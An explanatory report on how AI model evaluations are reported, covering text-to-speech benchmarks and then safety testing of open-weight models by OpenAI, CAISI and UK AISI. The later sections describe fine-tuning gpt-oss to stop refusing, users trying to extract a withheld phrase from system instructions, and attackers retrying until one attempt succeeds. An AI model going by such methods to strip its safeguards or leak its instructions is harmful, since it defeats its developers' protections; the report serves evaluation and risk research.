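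| What to report | Fish Audio S2 | MagpieTTS |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | Not stated for quality scores; its own serving engine for speed | Two versions of the weights |
| Seeds, repeats and discarded attempts | No | No |
| Failure types and worst cases | No counts; average voice stability on long texts | No |
| Margins of error | For one test | No |
| Decoding settings | No | Only in example commands |
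| Software versions | Names the engine without a version | Yes |
| Judge validation | Yes, for the model that graded expressive speech | No |
| Cost and delay | Speed on one graphics processor, no cost | No figures |

Fish Audio says it designed the last stage of training to reduce hallucinations, skipped tokens and changes of voice. The model generates several readings of each text and is rewarded for those that score above the group's average. Fish Audio shows the reward rising during training but doesn't count these faults before or after. On hard Chinese texts, the average error rate fell from 17.00% for the previous model to 5.99% for S2. The improvement could come from fewer readings that failed completely, fewer wrong characters in otherwise good speech, or both.

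The lack of counts matters most in the long-text test. VibeVoice had a word error rate of 28.0% in English, compared with 4.38% for S2 and 1.11 to 1.29% for VibeVoice in its own developers' tests. Without counts, readers can't tell whether most of its recordings were slightly wrong or a few failed completely. Fish Audio also shortened the longer texts to fit S2's limits, so the English recordings should average roughly two and a half minutes, while Microsoft built VibeVoice for recordings of up to 90 minutes.

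Fish Audio also compares S2 with the hosted services of ElevenLabs and MiniMax, but it gives no dates for the hosted results. S2 had the lowest error rate in 11 of 24 languages. In German, its error rate was 0.550% and ElevenLabs's was 0.572%, a difference of about one word in 4,500. Without a margin of error, readers can't tell whether that difference is due to chance. Only the test of how human the speech sounds has margins of error, and the intervals for S2 (0.477 to 0.489) and its predecessor (0.471 to 0.486) overlap. Comparing the two models' scores on each text might still show a difference.

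The most useful part of Fish Audio's report on S2 is its check of the automated judge against human experts. Fish Audio used Gemini 3 Pro to decide whether S2 had produced a requested laugh, breath or whisper in the right place. On 200 clips, Gemini agreed with the experts 76.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). According to Gemini, S2 produced the requested sound 88.1% of the time in English. A judge that disagrees with experts on nearly a quarter of clips can't precisely measure a failure rate of 12%, and Fish Audio recommends it only for preliminary screening and relative comparisons.

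Fish Audio's S2 generates a second of audio in 0.195 seconds on an Nvidia H200. The company gives the wait for the first sound as "below 100 ms" in one place and "as low as 100 ms" in another. Both seem to be best-case figures, and users of a voice assistant would notice slower responses.

NVIDIA is clearer about versions. Its card compares the error rates of v2607, the latest version, with those of v2602 in four languages and gives instructions for downloading a specific version. But the card lists three ways to run the model, and they don't all use the same weights. The Python example loads the latest version, the instructions for a lighter local program use v2602, and the hosted API runs a version that the card doesn't specify. The choice affects accuracy, since the character error rate in French was 2.70% for v2602 and 1.54% for v2607.

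The changes in other languages are harder to interpret. The error rate rose from 0.34% to 0.37% in English and from 0.66% to 0.80% in German, but NVIDIA gives no margins of error. It also does not state which settings produced the scores. Its example command for testing uses a strength of 2.5 for guidance, a method that makes the speech follow the text more closely, while its example for reading one sentence omits this setting.

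The model card lists public test sets for six languages and describes the other test sets as internal. It also explains how to run NVIDIA's evaluation program, so outsiders could repeat the public tests with several seeds and add the missing counts. They couldn't do this if the model were available only through a service that returned finished outputs.

### Safety checks outside the weights

A safety test also has to state whether it covers the model alone or the model with its safeguards, because a hosted service's classifiers and monitors don't come with a download. OpenAI calls its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the systems and decide how to protect them. Testing OpenAI's hosted models with all their safeguards would be little help in judging the safety of a copy of gpt-oss on someone's own server.

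Developers may use written instructions to the model in place of a missing filter, but instructions give weaker protection. In one OpenAI test, the system instructions told the model to withhold a phrase unless a secret condition was met, and users tried to trick it into giving the phrase anyway. The hosted o4-mini scored 0.917, gpt-oss-120b 0.780 and gpt-oss-20b 0.639. OpenAI also warns developers to filter the gpt-oss models' reasoning before showing it to users, because it may contain invented or unsafe content.

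Every copy of a model includes the protections built into its weights. NVIDIA removed voice cloning from the current MagpieTTS "for security reasons", so nobody has to remember to switch on a filter. However, the page where NVIDIA states this also links to earlier versions, which may still be able to clone voices. People can also retrain open weights to undo a protection.

#### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

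OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b as released and also in a version it had deliberately made more dangerous. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that a key flaw in earlier assessments of open models was that they measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker could train the refusals away. The team therefore trained the model to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared this version with OpenAI's o3 and with other open models.

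The altered model stayed below OpenAI's "High" capability level in both areas. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI adopted 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent.

This is a stronger test than counting refusals, but OpenAI was judging its own release, and later attackers with better methods could get more out of the same weights. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk. They also tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, so their scores aren't exactly comparable with the model card's.

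For deliberate misuse, pass@k (the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds) is more relevant than the average success rate, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If a model completes a harmful task on 10% of independent attempts, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A low average success rate therefore understates the risk, unless each attempt is expensive or easy to detect.

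#### How CAISI tested weights and endpoints

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, tests open models after their release. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran the weights on cloud graphics processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It then reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, to rule out a mistake in its setup. The hosts with faulty templates and old software might have found their errors before their customers did if they had run the same check.

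CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the leading US models, while DeepSeek's published scores suggested about two. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, and some of them weren't public. Its report on another open model, GLM-5.2, also lists CAISI's results beside the developer's and notes that the developer reported none for cybersecurity.

In its cost comparison, CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities on hardware it controlled but calculated the cost from DeepSeek's prices for hosted access. It also counted only tasks that both models in the comparison had solved, which leaves out the money a user would spend on failed attempts.

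Running the weights can also show where a behaviour comes from. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models sometimes repeated Chinese government positions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that, because the weights run locally, this censorship seems to be part of the model rather than a filter in the service.

Kimi K3 was harder to test because its weights weren't out yet. UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the planned release. They write that the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited them to a selection of tests. They ran the closed US models with the public versions' safeguards switched off. This is the right comparison for what the models can do, but it doesn't show how much help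 an ordinary customer could get from each service.

Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way as other open models once the weights were available. A downloaded copy could give different results because Moonshot's service has included components that the weights don't contain, such as the Enforcer for Kimi K2's tool calls.
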